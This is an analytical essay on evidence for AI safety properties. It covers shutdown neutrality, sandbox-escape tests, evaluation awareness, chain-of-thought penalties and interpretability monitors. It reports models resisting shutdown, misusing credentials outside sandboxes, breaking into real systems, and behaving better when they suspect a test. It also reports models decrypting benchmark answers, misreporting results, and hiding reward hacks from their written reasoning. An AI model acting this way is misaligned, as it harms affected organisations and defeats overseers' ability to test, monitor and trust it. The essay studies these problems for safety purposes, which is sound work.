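Thorstad doubts that the case for training models not to resist shutdown is strong enough. He addresses arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe because nobody could shut it down. Those arguments assume that agents would resist shutdown even when continuing to run would lead to the catastrophe. A study of maths problems can't establish that, and most of the stubborn resistance in it came from one model.

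He also objects to Thornley's 2024 theorem. He argues that an agent may prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop once someone has asked it to, just as his dog wants to eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told. A request to stop is evidence that something is going wrong, and an agent with any concern for people's wishes has a further reason to comply. This argument is persuasive for agents whose values are roughly right, but Thornley designed POST for agents whose values are wrong. An agent that cares only about paperclips, for example, has no reason of its own to care about the request. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how likely agents are to have badly wrong values.

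Thorstad also objects that neutrality reduces performance. In the gridworld with coins worth 2 and 4, a fully neutral agent collects 3 on average, and an ordinary one collects 4. If the coin behind the button were worth 1,000, the neutral agent would still press the button only half the time and would average 501. Thorstad compares the neutral agent's reasoning to that of a tax dodger who reasons that he will be richer if he doesn't pay, whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely.

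Thornley answers the charge of bad reasoning by distinguishing the agent from the tax dodger, who should care about the odds because he prefers freedom to jail. An agent that satisfies POST has no preference between a long run and a short one, so it loses nothing by its own standards. Real agents would also rarely face the gridworld's choice between two certain lengths, so they would have little reason to choose at random.

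This means the agent isn't irrational, but the user may well prefer the longer run and so still lose out. The loss is modest in the example of the mayor's speech, where the expected score is 6.0 when 6.5 was available. A model that gives up the half point is doing what its trainers wanted. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness leaves out this loss, and they plan to measure it.

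### The property at switch-on

Before DReST training, Qwen lacked Neutrality, choosing the longer run almost every time. Training takes place before deployment, so the trained network could in principle satisfy Neutrality from its first deployed step. Nobody can confirm this by inspecting the network, as they could with Holtman's planner, and the theorem covers only policies that maximise the reward. The developer can therefore only estimate from tests whether the network satisfies Neutrality.

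A model that passed 500 independent tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 0.6 per cent on tests of that kind, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, an agent that faced 1,000 such choices a day might fail six times a day. The estimate also covers only situations like the ones tested. For example, with the same requests and signature check, Qwen 3.8 failed to comply in 0.9 per cent of tests on SWE-bench and 11.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in real use, and any further training can make the estimate out of date by changing the network.

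## Penalties on a language model's actions and on its written reasoning

A developer who can't confirm a safety property by inspecting a network has two kinds of evidence. The first is the model's actions, which software can log and check against world predicates, or conditions on measurable states of the world. The second is closer to the computation, and includes the reasoning that many models write out before they answer and the numbers the network computes as it runs. The developer can use either kind to penalize the model during training.

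### Files outside the sandbox

AI agents often work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks they can reach. Some sandboxes have flaws that let an agent out. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic tests what its Claude models do in a flawed sandbox. The researchers give the model a routine task in a sandbox they have deliberately weakened, and something outside the sandbox would help the model finish the task.

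The test has 26 kinds of flawed sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). The bait is a file, a credential such as a password, or a simulated internet service. The instructions may stress urgency, but they never include a request to leave the sandbox or permission to use anything outside it. Everything runs inside a second, hardened sandbox, so the model can't harm real systems.

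Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. The figure was 3.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for the older Mythos 5.

Anthropic's researchers separately count how often a model reaches outside the sandbox or tries to, how often it uses what is there, and how often it does so without reasonable authority. The 3.1 per cent figure probably belongs to the second count. For the third, 杨 gives 25.8 per cent for Mythos 5, 12.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6 and 1.6 per cent for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. The last group still reached outside, or tried to, in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios, so they misused something in roughly 2 to 8 per cent of the cases where they reached out.

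A log is enough to determine the first two counts. The third requires a judgement about what the task allowed, so it is more like `human_is_restrained` than `vase_is_broken`. For example, an agent that has to repair a broken login might reasonably regard a spare key as part of the job.

If the 3.1 per cent came from 1,700 independent runs, chance alone could move it by about 0.8 percentage points either way. The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 therefore means nothing, but the drop from 39 per cent is far too large to be luck. (The scenarios share 26 kinds of sandbox, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.)

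The count shows that the newer model behaved much better in these scenarios. It doesn't measure the probability of misuse in ordinary work, because the researchers chose scenarios that would tempt the model and switched off the safeguards that Anthropic's products have. Anthropic's researchers think training on examples and tasks with clear boundaries may have contributed to the improvement, but they aren't sure.

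Adding a few sentences to the prompt also reduced attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68 to 96 per cent. These sentences described the sandbox and its limits, and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission. The researchers then added a tool for reporting flaws and an automatic check on each command before it ran. With all three measures, misuse fell to zero in five models and to 0.1 per cent in Mythos 5. The check on commands is a kind of shield, so part of this safety comes from outside the model.

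### When the model suspects a test

Suppose a model suspects a test in a share *t* of the scenarios. Let *m*₁ be the rate at which it uses outside resources when it suspects a test, and *m*₀ the rate when it doesn't. The researchers observe only the average,

*t* × *m*₁ + (1 − *t*) × *m*₀.

If this is 3.1 per cent and the model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, *m*₀ depends only on *t*. It is 6.2 per cent if *t* is 50 per cent, and 31 per cent if *t* is 90 per cent. In the second case, most of the improvement on Mythos 5 could disappear in real use, where the model might rarely suspect a test. These values of *t* are only examples, but we can't rule them out from the count alone.

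In a related measurement published by Anthropic, each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behaviour got a score from 1 to 10 for awareness of being tested. A score of 6 or more meant that readings from inside the network linked the awareness to something the model chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored that high, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. The audit is a different test from the one with the sandboxes, so the 43 per cent can't simply be used as *t* in the formula. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much, or even in which direction, the awareness changes the model's behaviour.

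A model that thinks it is in a simulation may be less careful, in which case a test could overstate how badly it behaves elsewhere. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet.

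A model that recognises a test can also get the answers without doing the task. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where a model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted the benchmark's answers, so its score no longer measured how well it could search.

Some counts are easier to interpret because the model's actions had real consequences, so there is no question of whether it would do the same outside a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's safeguards against hacking were off, so the 21 per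 cent rate isn't an estimate for its products.

Anthropic has become less confident as a result. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, and cited the incidents as a reason.

### Indifference to being tested

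All these counts would be easier to interpret if the model behaved the same way whether or not it suspected a test, a property called evaluation invariance. This property has the same form as Holtman's S2, with the model's beliefs about who is watching in place of what controls a terminal. Neither property can be established from a single run.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a matched comparison of this kind. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The task offered a tempting shortcut. Half of the comparison added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

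| Model | Took the shortcut, without the line | Took it, with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model took the shortcut less often in both conditions, but the line changed its behaviour much more. This is fairly direct evidence against evaluation invariance in this one environment. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The model may also have suspected a test in many runs without the line. If so, the 34 per cent underestimates how often it takes the shortcut when it suspects nothing.

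The same experiments showed the risk of relying on a model's own account of its work. Fable 5.2 seemed so honest that peralice at first thought the cases marked as cheating were grader errors. A closer look at the code revealed that the model had misreported numbers in its solutions.

### A penalty on the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers read it for signs of problems that the answer alone wouldn't reveal. The chain of thought is still text that the network produces, and it can omit things, as Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) pointed out.

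*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning also. Reward hacking means collecting the reward without doing the task as its designers intended. For example, a model might write a program that returns the answers the tests expect without calculating them.

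The run was small and didn't contribute to any model that Google released. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). In the first two rows of the table, the starting level is set to 100.

| Measurement | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | 100 | 126 |
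| Words about hacking in the reasoning | 100 | 39 |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |

Anyone who read only the model's written reasoning would have seen a 61 per cent improvement while its actions got worse. If the signs in the first row are proportional to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, of which 11 were silent, there were 126 at the end, of which 46 were silent. Silent shortcuts became about four times as common.

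By the same arithmetic, shortcuts that the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The number of words about shortcuts fell much faster, perhaps because the model discussed each shortcut more briefly or stopped discussing shortcuts it didn't take.

Google also had a comparable run in which the reasoning no longer counted toward the penalty. Talk about hacking stayed roughly constant throughout that run, so the penalty probably caused the drop. However, two small runs aren't enough to estimate how large the effect would be elsewhere.

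To see why, suppose a shortcut earns 1 point more than an honest solution, and the penalty is 5 points. The table gives each score relative to an honest solution.

| What the model does | Penalty for the shortcut itself | Penalty for mentioning it |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the task honestly | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | −4 | −4 |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | −4 | 1 |

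An honest solution scores best when the penalty is on the shortcut itself and a check always detects it. If the penalty is instead on mentioning the shortcut in the written reasoning, taking the shortcut silently scores best, and raising the penalty to 5,000 points wouldn't change that. The model can learn to do this without planning any deception, because training strengthens whatever scored well, and some high-scoring solutions happened to use the shortcut without mentioning it.

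Leaving a shortcut out of its written reasoning can make a model worse at hard problems, because writing out the steps helps it solve them. If the omission made the model fail often enough, training would favor the honest solution. This may partly explain why the model in Google's run still mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts at the end. But this disadvantage is probably shrinking. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

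Before the penalty, the wording of the model's reasoning was useful evidence of its conduct because nothing in training discouraged the model from describing that conduct accurately. The penalty made the wording another measured signal, like the camera's reading of the vase, and the model learned to change the wording without changing its conduct. Dragan and Popa cite the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

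Penalties on actions have a version of this problem too, since a model can learn the shortcuts that a check misses, as with the sensors around the compute core. But improving that check leaves fewer shortcuts the model can benefit from. When the check instead looks for mentions of shortcuts in the model's written reasoning, improving it only strengthens the incentive not to mention them.

### Translating internal activity into text

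Researchers can also try to directly read a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent what it is working on at each stage of its calculation. These are available even when the model doesn't write out its reasoning, but a person can't make sense of the raw numbers.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate them with two further networks, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

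1. The first network receives an activation and writes a short description in ordinary language.
2. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the original numbers.
3. Training rewards both networks for an accurate reconstruction.

If the description left out something important, the second network would rebuild the activation less accurately, so the text has to carry information. But a false sentence that the second network decodes correctly gets the same reward as a true one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations, but they found that the explanations became more informative as training went on. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model took its situation for a test and didn't say so. The researchers confirmed these findings with other methods.

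Another tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which concepts a model is representing partway through its calculation. It averages measurements from many positions in many texts, and some are noisy enough to corrupt the average. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe an improved version that groups similar activations, largely discards the groups with poor measurements, and filters out spurious words. In preliminary results, this version recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

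Lindsey's update explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritises such tools. The team used to aim for a full account of how a network works, but that has proved difficult. Translating a network's activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on it. The need for these tools is also growing, because written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

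An unreliable reading can still help decide where to look. When Anthropic searched for more incidents like the four break-ins, it scanned about 481 million transcripts for simple signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents, but no others that were as serious. Nearly all the flags were false alarms, which was acceptable because a flag only triggered another look.

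Errors in these tools also affect the figures on test awareness. The 43 per cent figure for Mythos 5.2 depends on readings from inside the network, an investigator's interpretation of them and a judge's score. This is the best available kind of evidence about something the model may never mention, but it is indirect.

### Built in or measured

Holtman's learner is indifferent to the terminal's signal because its predictor for the rest of the world doesn't take that signal as an input. Nobody has to measure this indifference, so there is no measurement for further training to distort. But researchers can only estimate a language model's evaluation invariance or its willingness to use somebody else's password. Further training can change the model's behavior, the measurement, or the relationship between them.

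The distinction applies even to evidence from inside the network. Activations are as internal as anything in a language model, but "the monitor finds no sign of deception in the activations" is still a measurement. If a developer penalized the model for such signs, training could change the activations instead of the conduct, as it changed the wording in Google's run. That run doesn't prove this would happen, but training adjusts the parameters that produce both the activations and the text.

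Designers can still build some properties into the system around a network. The hardened outer sandbox contains the model whatever it has learned, provided the sandbox itself has no flaws. Training software can also keep the written reasoning away from the part that assigns penalties. This resembles the missing input in Holtman's learner, and an engineer can confirm it by reading the code. It removes one pressure that would make the reasoning less truthful, though it doesn't make the reasoning truthful. Both protections depend on the system being set up as planned. Google's penalty reached the reasoning by mistake, and the four break-ins happened because a supposedly isolated simulation was connected to the internet.

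A developer can also keep a monitor out of the reward and use it to reject finished models. Suppose one training run in five produces a model that misuses credentials, and the monitor catches 80 per cent of those models with no false alarms. If the developer discards every flagged model, the share of bad models falls from 20 per cent to about 5 per cent. The monitor has already missed every bad model that remains, so running it again would add no reassurance.
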